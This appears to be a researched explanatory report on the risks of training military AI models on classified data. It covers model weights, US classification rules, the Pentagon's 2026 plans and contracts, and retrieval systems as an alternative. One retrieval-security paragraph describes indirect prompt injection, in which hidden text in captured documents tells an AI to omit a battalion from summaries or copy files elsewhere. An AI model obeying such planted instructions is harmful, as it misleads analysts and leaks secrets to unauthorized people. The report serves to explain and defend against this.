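# Training military AI models on classified intelligence: the security risks of putting secrets into model weights

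## How a model holds what it learned, and how classified information is protected

Military and intelligence agencies keep large archives of classified surveillance reports, intercepted messages and battlefield assessments. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work with that material in two ways. Staff can give the model a secret document and ask a question about it, or engineers can train the model on the archive, which then helps to set the numbers inside the model. According to The Decoder, until 2026 models on classified American networks could read secret data but not learn from it. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to the story, as quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI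 companies to train on classified data*, intelligence "could become embedded into the models themselves". This worries people because of how models store information and how governments guard documents.

### What training does to a model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, but a rare name may take several. The model takes a sequence of tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

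The weights determine those probabilities. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's output for a given input. Modern models are neural networks, in which data passes through layers of connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that each weight is the strength of one connection. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. They are stored on disk as a very long list of numbers, with no sentences and no index.

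Training sets the numbers. The software takes a stretch of real text, hides the next token and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. If the model gave it one chance in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9; at one chance in two it is about 0.7. The software then works out, for every weight, whether a small rise or a small fall would reduce the loss, and shifts the weight that way:

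*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and η is a small step size. Training a large model repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Each example changes many weights by tiny amounts, so the final value of any one weight depends on many examples.

Developers train models in stages, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes in its guide to attacks on AI systems. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and gives the model its general command of language and facts. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised body of data, such as legal contracts or intelligence reports. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a complete new set of weights as large as the original. This is expensive for a model the size of GPT-3, and very expensive if done separately for each customer.

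Engineers can train far fewer weights by using an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The usual kind comes from the paper *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix *W*₀ with *d*₁ rows and *d*₂ columns, LoRA leaves *W*₀ unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *B* (*d*₁ rows, *r* columns) and *A* (*r* rows, *d*₂ columns), with *r* much smaller than *d*₁ or *d*₂. If *W*₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and *r* is 8, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 65,536. Across all of GPT-3, LoRA can reduce the count by a factor of up to 10,000. In the paper's experiments on four models, it matched or beat full fine-tuning.

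*DAgent* (2025), a paper on software that writes reports from databases, notes that engineers can merge a trained adapter into the original weights or keep it separate as a plug-in. They can also combine several plug-ins in one model, and *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for doing so. Keeping an adapter separate matters to an agency with secrets, because the adapter is then a file that the agency can lock up, issue to one office or erase without changing the base model. After a merge there is a single set of weights, with nothing to mark which part came from the adapter.

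Using a finished model does not change its weights. When a user types a question or attaches a document, the text goes into the model's context, the tokens from which it calculates its answer. Retrieval systems also fetch documents from a store and add them to the context. Text in the context can completely shape an answer, but once the session is cleared, the next user gets the same model as before. Training on the same text changes the weights, and everyone who uses the model afterwards gets the changed version.

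Clearing a session removes its contents from the model, but the software around the model may keep transcripts, and a developer may later train on them. In a notice on AI and classified information, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which supervises the US classification system, distinguishes "closed" AI systems, which change only when developers or administrators modify them, from "open" ones, which may update their internal parameters as new data comes in. Its examples of closed systems include models with periodic planned updates, so an agency that buys a closed system would still want to ask what goes into the updates.

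### How the United States guards a secret document

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) is the basis for the American classification rules. It was still in force in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. The order sets three levels by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

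The order sets three conditions for reading a classified file. The agency must have found the person eligible, which is what people mean by a clearance; the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement; and the person must have a need to know, meaning that they require "specific classified information" for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to all Top Secret files. For example, an analyst who tracks submarines has no claim to read about an informant in a harbour.

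A few senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, can restrict some information further by creating what the order calls a special access program, generally known in this kind of work as a compartment. Only people the agency has specifically admitted can see the information in it. To create one, an official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level are not enough. Under the order, the number of people with access should be "reasonably small". Two analysts with the same clearance can therefore have access to different compartments.

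The rules also cover rooms and machines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010) implements the order in detail, and even requires some Top Secret safes to be inspected every two hours. An accredited facility is one that the government has approved for classified work at a given level, and other agencies must normally accept that approval as it stands. ISOO's notice forbids agency staff to enter classified information into an AI system connected to an environment without this accreditation. The June *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for a roadmap towards high-security AI computing facilities. It also orders exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves", an enclave being a separately secured part of a network. Accreditation controls where the machine is and who can get near it, but does not separate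 one authorised user of the machine from another.

Agencies must have measures that limit access to classified information to authorised people. Where technical, physical and personnel controls are insufficient, agencies must add administrative controls, which may include records of who received, opened, copied or destroyed the information. For Top Secret material from a foreign government, these records are always required, and someone must witness the destruction. On a computer network, the record is usually an audit log, an automatic list of who opened which file and when. Copies are subject to the same controls as originals. Destruction must be thorough enough that nobody could recognise or reconstruct the information.

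A classified file has a label, a list of permitted readers and a record of who opened it. An agency can also label and lock the file that contains all of a model's weights, and log everyone who copies it. But no particular weight in that file belongs to a particular report, so a security officer can't attach a label or a list of readers to what the model learned from one report.

### One report, read and then trained on

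An invented report from March 2026 about an invented harbour, Port Velm, has three paragraphs. The first is marked (U), for unclassified, and describes the port's two deep-water berths. The second is marked (S), for Secret, and describes satellite photographs of twelve missile launchers in a warehouse. The third is marked (TS), for Top Secret, and reveals that a harbour pilot working for American intelligence watched a crew unload the launchers on the night of 3 March.

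The report takes the level of its most sensitive paragraph, so it is Top Secret. It also belongs to a compartment with the made-up name TALLOW, to which the agency has admitted forty people. Because releasing the report would expose a human source, it can stay classified for up to 75 years, until 2101. The classification marks on each paragraph let an office remove the information about the pilot and send the rest to readers with a Secret clearance.

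While the report is in an accredited file store, forty people and the store's administrators can open it. A log records each time someone does. To delete the report, staff erase the file, its backups and all recorded copies.

An analyst cleared for TALLOW gives the report to a language model as a document and asks when the launchers arrived. The network checks that the analyst belongs to the compartment and logs that the file was opened. The text enters the model's context, and the model answers that the launchers arrived on the night of 3 March. The analyst and any administrator with access to the session can see this exchange. A well-run system also logs the question and the answer. The answer needs a classification marking too, and the Code of Federal Regulations has a rule for the similar case of database queries. Under that rule, software that cannot work out the right marking for a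 result must apply the highest classification level in the database and add a warning.

Deletion here means clearing the session and erasing the transcript and any temporary copies. If the analyst pasted the answer into a memo, the memo is a new classified document and needs its own markings. The cleanup is a nuisance, but each of these items is a file that someone can find.

The next morning a colleague asks the same model the same question. She has a Top Secret clearance but has not been admitted to TALLOW. The network will not release the report to her session, and the weights contain nothing about the launchers. The model may reply that it has no information, or it may make up an answer, which would include the right date only by chance.

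Suppose instead that the agency fine-tunes a model on several thousand reports, including this one. When an engineer copies the report into the training set, the ordinary rules still work. The copy is as secret as the original, the log can show who made it, and it can be deleted by removing it from the set before training starts. But the engineer who handles the set needs admission to TALLOW and every other compartment represented in it, which conflicts with the aim of keeping each compartment small. Under the Pentagon's plan, The Decoder reports, company staff would need a security clearance to access the data, though a clearance alone would not admit anyone to TALLOW.

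When training begins, the software breaks the report into tokens and reaches the words "unloaded the launchers on the night of 3". The model, which has no record of the event, gives "March" a probability of perhaps 0.08. The software shifts the weights so that "March" becomes a little more likely after those words, and does the same for the tokens that describe the pilot. The next report moves many of the same weights again. An engineer can log that the Port Velm report went through at 14:07 and what the loss was, but not where in the weights the report ended up, because it isn't in any one place. Only people with access to the training set can see the report's text at this point, but removing the report from the set no longer undoes what it did to the weights.

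The agency installs the finished model for two thousand analysts, forty of whom are in TALLOW. The colleague asks her question again. The network checks that she may use the model, but not whether she is in TALLOW, because the software opens no TALLOW file. The log records her question and the model's reply, but has no entry for the Port Velm report. If the reply mentions a harbour pilot, it has no paragraph mark to alert her, or a security officer who later reads the log, that she has seen something she shouldn't have. It would take experiments to find out whether a model would reply like that after training on one short report among thousands.

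Training changes deletion most of all, because erasing the original report and the training copy leaves the weights as they are. According to NIST, exact removal means retraining the model from scratch or from a checkpoint, which is an earlier saved copy of the weights. Here the agency would go back to the weights from before fine-tuning and retrain on every report except this one. If it had kept the training in a separate adapter, it could erase the adapter in seconds, but it would lose what the adapter had gained from the other several thousand reports and would have to train a new one. It would also have to replace every copy of the old weights, including those on servers, in backups, and in any enclave that had received the model through an exchange. NIST also lists methods that need less computation, which adjust the weights to remove a record's influence, but notes that their guarantees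 are weaker.

An agency in this position needs to answer three questions. The first is who can get the secret out of the model by asking it questions, whether a colleague without access to the right compartment or someone with worse intentions. The second is who can take the model itself. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model the size of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and NTIA observes that a developer who has released weights to the public cannot rescind access to them. The third is whether anyone can remove the report from the model if the pilot's handler says it should never have gone into the training set.

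## The Pentagon's 2026 plan to let AI companies train on classified data

Most of what the public knows about the plan comes from a March 2026 article in MIT Technology Review by James O'Donnell, who cited an unnamed US defence official. In O'Donnell's account, engineers would place a copy of a company's model in an accredited data centre and train it there on classified data, producing a separate version for military use. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, would still own the data. Company staff with security clearances would see it only in rare cases.

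According to The Decoder, the Pentagon plans to test how well models perform with unclassified data before it moves on to classified data. O'Donnell's article gives commercial satellite imagery as an example. That order makes sense because an early failure would waste some money but would not leave the department with weights trained on informants' reports, which it would have to guard or destroy. But a good score on commercial imagery would show only that training improves the model's work. Testers would have to check for leaks separately, for instance by adding a few invented secrets to the unclassified data and seeing whether users can extract them.

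Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* included the caveat "if true" but described the plan as unsurprising, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already announced that he wanted an "AI-first" fighting force. The Department of War (2026) had issued his AI strategy in a memo on 9 January. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the memo orders the department's components to make their data centrally available for AI training and analysis. In remarks that appear in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that two decades of military and intelligence operations had given the United States an "asymmetric data advantage", and he wanted the services to open the silos in which they keep this data.

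Some of those silos exist because two offices bought incompatible software, and others because an official decided that only forty people should know about a harbour pilot. Opening the first kind is useful, but a team assembling a training set in a hurry could easily confuse the two and undo a security decision.

### What training could add

Military staff can already give a model a secret file and ask questions about it. Training on such files could also teach the model the code names, abbreviations and report formats that intelligence agencies use, which a model trained on the public internet has rarely seen. Fortune (2026) compares the military's position to that of a company that trains its own version of ChatGPT or Claude on its most important files, which could make the assistant fluent in the company's language.

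Training might also teach a model skills that are hard to put into a document. An analyst who has studied satellite photographs for ten years may be able to tell a missile launcher under a tarpaulin from a mobile crane without being able to write down how. A model might learn the difference by training on hundreds of thousands of images that analysts have labelled. A retrieval system could fetch earlier photographs of the warehouse at Port Velm, the invented harbour from the last section, but a handful of examples might not be enough.

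For this purpose the department wants the weights to hold general patterns and doesn't need them to hold the pilot's story, but ordinary training doesn't separate the two. The department can choose the training data, though, and the choice matters because agents' reports would contain far more about informants than labelled images from one satellite programme would. O'Donnell's article doesn't make clear which kind of data the Pentagon has in mind, and The Decoder mentions both surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

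It is also unclear whether training would beat a good retrieval system by enough to justify the risk. The unclassified trials could answer that question if the testers compare the trained model with a retrieval system, and not only with the untrained model.

### Where the secrets could go

O'Donnell's article also cites Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Mehta considers leaks between military users the hard problem, but thinks the department can largely avoid leaks to the internet or back to the AI company.

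The first judgment follows from how the department would use such a model. A model trained on many offices' files is most valuable if many offices can use it, but those offices have different clearances and belong to different compartments. The department could train a separate model for each group of people with the same access, but each model would learn from less data. An analyst in three compartments would need three models, none of which could connect facts from different compartments. Researchers have also tried to restrict a single model's output according to each user's clearances. If that doesn't work reliably, the department has to choose between a model that few people are allowed to use and one that may reveal information to people who aren't cleared for it.

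Mehta's more optimistic judgment depends on the company's model being trained inside the accredited data centre and the trained weights never leaving it. Nothing then comes back to the company, so it learns nothing from the classified data. Users reach the model over a classified network with no connection to the public internet, so a secret that turns up in an answer stays among people with some kind of clearance.

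In practice, information might return to the company in many ways. Engineers trying to find out why a model performs badly want to see the questions it got wrong. A company may want to use what it has learned from military work to improve its next commercial model. Cleared staff remember what they have learned, as they do in every other defence programme. The department can forbid or filter each of these, but it has to do so deliberately. Mehta's view also covers only leaks through the ordinary running of the system, not a spy stealing the weights.

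Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst who now studies defence technology at CSIS, told *Fortune* that perhaps one or two hundred people inside the intelligence community care deeply about this problem, and that millions of business people will face it with lower stakes. *Fortune*'s examples include a law firm's case documents and an investment bank's due diligence memos. Such firms often have to keep one client's affairs from the staff who work for another. A bank that trained one assistant on all its deals would have much the same problem as the Pentagon, because the assistant could reveal secrets to the wrong colleague even if outsiders might never see them. This could help the Pentagon, since companies with money at stake will pay for solutions. However, the kind of insurance that covers a bank against a lawsuit can't protect an informant from exposure.

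### What the contracts allow

The Pentagon had contracts with AI companies before the 2026 plan. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the companies may have received much less. OpenAI's award had become public in June, and according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*, the company would offer custom models for national security "on a limited basis".

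In September 2026, The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers for these deals that it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The government had blacked out much of the text, but the readable parts include an "information sharing" provision in all four companies' agreements. The provision let the companies receive datasets for benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well a model does a task, along with briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The companies in turn agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform.

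These provisions fall well short of permission to train on secret files. Developers normally keep a benchmark out of the training data, because a model that has seen the answers will get a misleadingly high score. A briefing informs people without changing the model's weights. But the contracts with all four companies also include the hope that this exchange will lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work that includes intelligence analysis. Refinement could mean fine-tuning, but it could equally mean better instructions to the model, a better retrieval system or changes to the next commercial release.

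The two-way exchange complicates Mehta's reassurance about leaks back to the company. Even if no file leaves the data centre, under the agreements company staff are meant to learn about military operations and use what they learn to develop their technology. The department would need a clear rule about which lessons from a classified training run staff may take back to the company's ordinary offices.

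One task in OpenAI's contract comes closer to the March plan. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of the contract numbered P00003. Under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", that version lists work OpenAI was to do on unspecified national security problems. The contract defines Mission Models as OpenAI models for national security use that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom turn down a request.

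OpenAI denies that it accepted that definition. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, called the document an earlier draft and said OpenAI had rejected the wording. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days later said it was not the final version. However, a separate document signed by both parties indicates that OpenAI agreed to version P00003 on 6 February 2026, though it doesn't establish which text that version contained.

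The heading matters more to the question of training than the argument about refusals does. It also appears in the version OpenAI signed on 27 February, which extended the deal to classified networks, but the government has redacted the whole description under it. The public can therefore see that the contract includes a task of refining models for national security, but not what the refining involves. OpenAI could make a model refuse less often by fine-tuning it on invented requests and suitable answers, without using any secret documents. The visible text is consistent with that, and also with fine-tuning on real intelligence.

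OpenAI published its own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the next day. It describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, never on devices in the field. OpenAI controls and can update its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around the model. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and safety researchers with clearances stay involved. In an update on 2 March, the company added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement.

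The post does not mention training with classified data, and the contract clauses in it govern what the department may do with the system. Several of the arrangements would still affect a training programme. If the model runs only in data centres, there are fewer copies of the trained weights for someone to lose or steal. Cleared engineers like these could run the training, and the amended contract that The Intercept obtained allows OpenAI's engineers to work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

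The limit on intelligence agencies concerns only who uses OpenAI's services. A military command that has no connection with the NSA may still hold hundreds of NSA reports, and the published wording does not address whether those reports could be used to train the command's own model.

Two researchers quoted in The Intercept object to how close the Pentagon and AI companies have become. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at Cambridge, concludes that company staff have been far more closely integrated into military AI development than people had understood. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticises a provision under which the companies forecast the risks of their own products. She sees a conflict of interest and wants independent assessment. Neither was discussing classified training specifically, but Khlaaf's objection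 applies to it with some force. Whether a trained model leaks is a technical question, and the company that trained it will know most about the answer but could also lose a contract over it.

### What happens when a supplier leaves

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' models on its classified networks. *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (DefenseScoop, 2026) lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI, along with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Other reports, such as *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026), count seven companies. The agreements are to deploy models on networks at Impact Level 6, the department's security standard for classified data in the cloud, and Impact Level 7, its strictest, which covers Top Secret material. The department promised faster "data synthesis"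 and better "situational understanding", both of which a model can provide by reading files. Its press release did not make clear which companies already had authority to operate on these networks.

Anthropic was missing from the list. According to Breaking Defense (2026), its model Claude had been the first of the original four companies' models to work on classified networks, through Palantir's Maven software. The company then refused to extend its contract without prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the software for all lawful purposes and designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A federal judge in California overturned one designation in August. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, maintained that a second, under a different law, remained in force while an appeals court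 in Washington considered it.

Michael also told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work in Maven had moved months earlier, and he expected to finish the move by the end of September.

The department could replace Claude fairly quickly because the secrets were in its own files. When a model only reads documents, engineers can connect a different model to them and adjust the software. If Claude had been trained on the documents, the department would have lost what Claude had learned and would have had to train the replacement from scratch. Keeping the training in an adapter would not have helped, because an adapter consists of adjustments to one model's weights and does not work on a competitor's.

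The old weights would also have been awkward to dispose of. After full fine-tuning, the same weights contain both the company's most valuable trade secret and the government's classified information, so neither side could keep its own property without also keeping the other's. A separate adapter would avoid this problem, because the department could return the base model without the adapter. According to OpenAI's account of its agreement, the company could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, so the problem may well come up again. O'Donnell reported who would own the data, but a contract for classified training would also have to specify who owns the weights.

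Michael has concluded that the department needs several suppliers, and he told CNBC in May that relying on any single partner was irresponsible. Having several suppliers would make the department less vulnerable to a dispute with one company, but training all their models on classified data would create more places from which a secret could leak. If the department trained three companies' models on the same reports, the reports would influence three sets of weights, perhaps in three data centres with three teams of company engineers.

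The department could instead train open-source models itself. The Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) notes that two of the newcomers, Nvidia and Reflection, make such models, which others can build on. If the department holds its own copy of a model's weights, its own staff can train it without outside engineers seeing the data, and no supplier can take the model away. The starting model may be less capable, however. Training in-house also would not solve Mehta's harder problem, because a model could still pass a secret to an analyst who should not see it, no matter who trained it.

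### Has the training begun?

None of the official announcements, published contracts or news reports described here shows that an AI company has trained a model on American classified data since March. The department has confirmed that it has contracts with the companies, puts their models on classified networks and wants its data available for AI training. The plan for classified training, including the data centre arrangement, the rare access for company staff and the unclassified trials, comes from O'Donnell's reporting. It is not known whether the trials have taken place, which companies would take part, which files they would use or who would be allowed to use the resulting models.

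GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon gives its whole workforce access to AI, operates at Impact Level 5, the level for sensitive information that is not classified. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes the military ChatGPT as a tool for unclassified work. Press coverage soon called the models on the platform "military-tuned", but this does not show that they were trained on classified data, because a company can tune a model for soldiers with public manuals, unclassified forms and different rules about what to refuse. Putting a model trained on secrets on such a platform would risk a spillage, meaning that classified information ends up on a system or with people not cleared for it.

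Outsiders may find it harder to follow what happens next. In November 2026 the CDAO, the office that awarded the 2025 contracts, became the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders and got a new website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the Pentagon to share as much about the new office as it had about the old one. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a foreign intelligence service would learn a lot about what the United States collects from a list of the files in a training set. But the department could disclose whether classified training is happening, and what tests a model must pass before use, without disclosing any of the files.

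Congress's defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI systems that covers insider threats, the poisoning of training data and tampering by adversaries. The department must then apply the framework's practices to contractors that develop, store or host AI for it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the department has to weigh the security benefits of these measures against how much they would slow AI down. They suspect the department will favour speed, because Hegseth, in his January memo, calls the risks of moving too slowly greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment".

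The same act requires a standard assessment of the AI models that the department uses, with a framework due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department and can't still be in research or testing. That definition would exclude the trials that come before classified training. It would also exclude a finished model that the department had trained on TALLOW's files and, as a precaution, given only to the compartment's forty members.

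## Models that read classified files without being trained on them

American agencies already do a lot of work with language models that were never trained on classified information. The usual method is retrieval, which adds passages from a store of documents to the model's context. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the small group of companies that build such systems for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Under a 2024 deal, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) ran the secure software and cloud services that hosted Anthropic's Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. Ask Sage, a Virginia company, sells an interface that lets staff use several commercial models to ask questions about their own restricted files. In April 2026, 14,000 teams in 27 government agencies subscribed to it.

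### A question about warships

German's example is an analyst who works on Iraq and wants the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. Before she asks, software turns the agency's reports, scans and tables into plain text and splits them into passages, typically a few hundred words long. A small model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so one about destroyers off Bahrain will end up close to one about naval deployments in the Gulf, even if they share few words. The system stores each vector in a database with the passage, the name of the report it came from and a record of who may read it.

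When the analyst types her question, the software converts that into a vector too. It then compares the question's vector *q* with the vector *d* of each passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The software ranks the passages by this number and keeps the top five or ten.

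A secure system looks up which files the analyst may read and searches only those. In German's version, the agency has given her a separate library for her work on Iraq, which contains no reports about China. Some systems instead search everything and then discard the results the user isn't allowed to see. This is riskier, because a single fault in the filtering would expose a secret passage, and even without a fault, the user could infer from a suspiciously short list of results that something had been hidden.

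The system then puts the chosen passages into the context of a commercial model, such as Google's Gemini, running on secure servers. Suppose Monday's report listed nine ships and Thursday's recorded two departures. Given both passages, the model can answer that seven ships remain and cite the two reports. The system logs the question, the passages and the answer. German reports that many secure systems then erase the session's questions and answers from their memory.

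If the analyst asks for the names of American informants in China, the model can't reveal them however she words the request, because the names are neither in her library nor in the model's weights. The main security advantage of retrieval over training is that the agency doesn't have to rely on the model to withhold secrets, since ordinary software decides what she can see before the model receives any text.

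Emily Harding, the former CIA analyst at CSIS, calls the problem "kind of a Catch-22". If an agency gives a model enough information to do its job, "it knows too much", and if it doesn't, the model can't do the job. Retrieval eases the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The same model can search many files for one person and only a few for another, but if a Chinese missile sale explains why the two ships left the Gulf, the Iraq analyst's assistant will not find the explanation. She couldn't have found it in her own files either, and the agency accepted that limitation when it divided up its secrets.

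Harding works for a think tank, but most of the others who recommend retrieval in German's article have sold it. Brian Raymond warns that "compartmentalization goes out the window" with a model trained on everything. He runs Unstructured, which converts files so that retrieval systems can search them. The chief executive of Arize, which monitors such systems for errors, would not deploy an AI without a product from Arize or a competitor. Nicolas Chaillan, who estimates the market at about $2 billion, founded Ask Sage and left in February 2026, a few months after another company bought it for $250 million. The argument about permissions holds no matter who makes it, but people who sell a product are unlikely to dwell on how it fails.

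### How secrets escape from a retrieval system

The permissions have to be right, and splitting documents into passages makes that harder. The third paragraph of the Port Velm report, for example, is marked Top Secret because it describes the harbour pilot. If the software cuts that paragraph in two, the second half has no mark, and a system that reads permissions from the marks might show what it says about the pilot to anyone. The safe rule is to give every passage the restrictions of the whole report, but that hides the paragraph about missile launchers from people with a Secret clearance who are entitled to read it. Permissions also change. If an analyst leaves the TALLOW compartment on a Friday afternoon and the database doesn't update its access lists until Sunday night, she can still retrieve TALLOW material over the weekend.

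Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, faced this problem with a chatbot called Terrier. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes how the laboratory connected previously separate stores of weapons documents on its classified network, including records from a closed plutonium factory in Colorado. Bartman reports that the team has overcome one of the obstacles, making sure that each user had the right clearance and need to know. Researchers can now search more than two million documents, so a wrong permission setting matters more than it used to. A folder that was open to too many people might have gone unnoticed for decades because nobody would have thought to look in it, but a search engine searches every folder it can reach.

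Terrier's early scanning software often misread old typed and handwritten pages, so the system indexed them badly and searches missed them. The laboratory has been rescanning them with better tools and using language models to write summaries and pick out keywords, which weapons experts can review. Terrier's manager, Tiffany Clendenin, estimates that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the collection by hand. Training a model on the archive would not remove the need to rescan, because the model would learn from the same misread pages.

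Secrets can also leak through logs and temporary copies. An ordinary commercial chatbot keeps transcripts and may also hold the text of an uploaded file in a cache, a temporary store that the company's staff may be able to see. Sandia National Laboratories, another of the nuclear weapons laboratories, dealt with this by setting up its own copy of ChatGPT in a separate part of Microsoft's cloud. Sandia's *SandiaAI chat* explains that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the questions and answers, and that the system does not learn from earlier questions. Even with such an arrangement, the staff who investigate leaks want a full log of every question, while the staff who clean up after a spillage want as few copies as possible. A log of analysts' questions is also worth stealing because it shows what the agency doesn't know.

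Documents can also contain instructions meant for the model. A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved passages as a single text, and it may follow a command that appears in a passage. NIST's guide to attacks on AI calls this indirect prompt injection. It is a particular concern for intelligence agencies because their adversaries wrote many of the documents they collect. An officer who expects the Americans to copy his files could add a line in white letters on a white page, telling any AI system to leave a certain missile battalion out of its summary. If the model only answers questions, such a line can mislead the analyst using it. If the model can also send messages or move files, the line might make it copy other documents the analyst is allowed to open to an unauthorized location. A model trained on classified data would be just as vulnerable whenever it read new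 documents.

An answer can also reveal more than any of the files behind it. An analyst may have permission to read one report with an informant's travel dates, another with the date of a meeting and a third with a list of the people who attended. None of these reports identifies the informant, but a model could do so by combining them. Under Executive Order 13526, a compilation can be classified even when its separate items are not, so software that gives each answer the highest marking among its sources would sometimes mark it too low. A careful human could make the same connection, but a model can make many more in the same time. Unlike a trained model, a retrieval system has a list of the passages it used, so a reviewer can work out how the information was revealed.

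All of this assumes that the document store is secure. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during a test with intelligence agencies. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, also quotes a stronger claim from Senator Mark Warner, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official cautioned that finding a weakness within hours did not mean that the model could exploit it in that time. An intruder in a document store gets complete, readable originals, which is worse than the fragments someone might extract from a model. But an agency that trained a model on the files would still need the originals, so it would have to guard both the store and the weights.

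### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Retrieval companies mostly build around another company's model, but OpenAI was closely involved in deploying its own models at Los Alamos, and the arrangements are unusually public. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. It would then move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore would share it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), Microsoft would take part in the deployment. For nuclear security work, the partners planned a "careful and selective review of use cases", and OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

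*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 Vox article by Joshua Keating, reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. The Venado supercomputer moved to the classified network in August, according to Vox. In a statement on 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said only that the move had happened "earlier this year", but it confirmed that o3 was running. Its plans for the machine included research on how plutonium ages and on safeguards against biological threats.

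Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, as they would any chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how fast people came to depend on it. The laboratory has since reported increased use of the models on Venado.

None of these accounts reports that anyone has fine-tuned o3 on classified data. Vox calls the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests "training data" for AI, but it does not mention any change to o3's weights. The work it describes is simulating how weapons behave under stress and analysing the laboratory's data in search of better materials. "Training data" may refer loosely to data that the model can read, or to data used to train other, more specialised models.

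If o3's weights have not changed since OpenAI delivered them, one copy can serve all three laboratories. A weapons designer at Livermore and a materials scientist at Sandia can use the same model without it revealing either person's files to the other.

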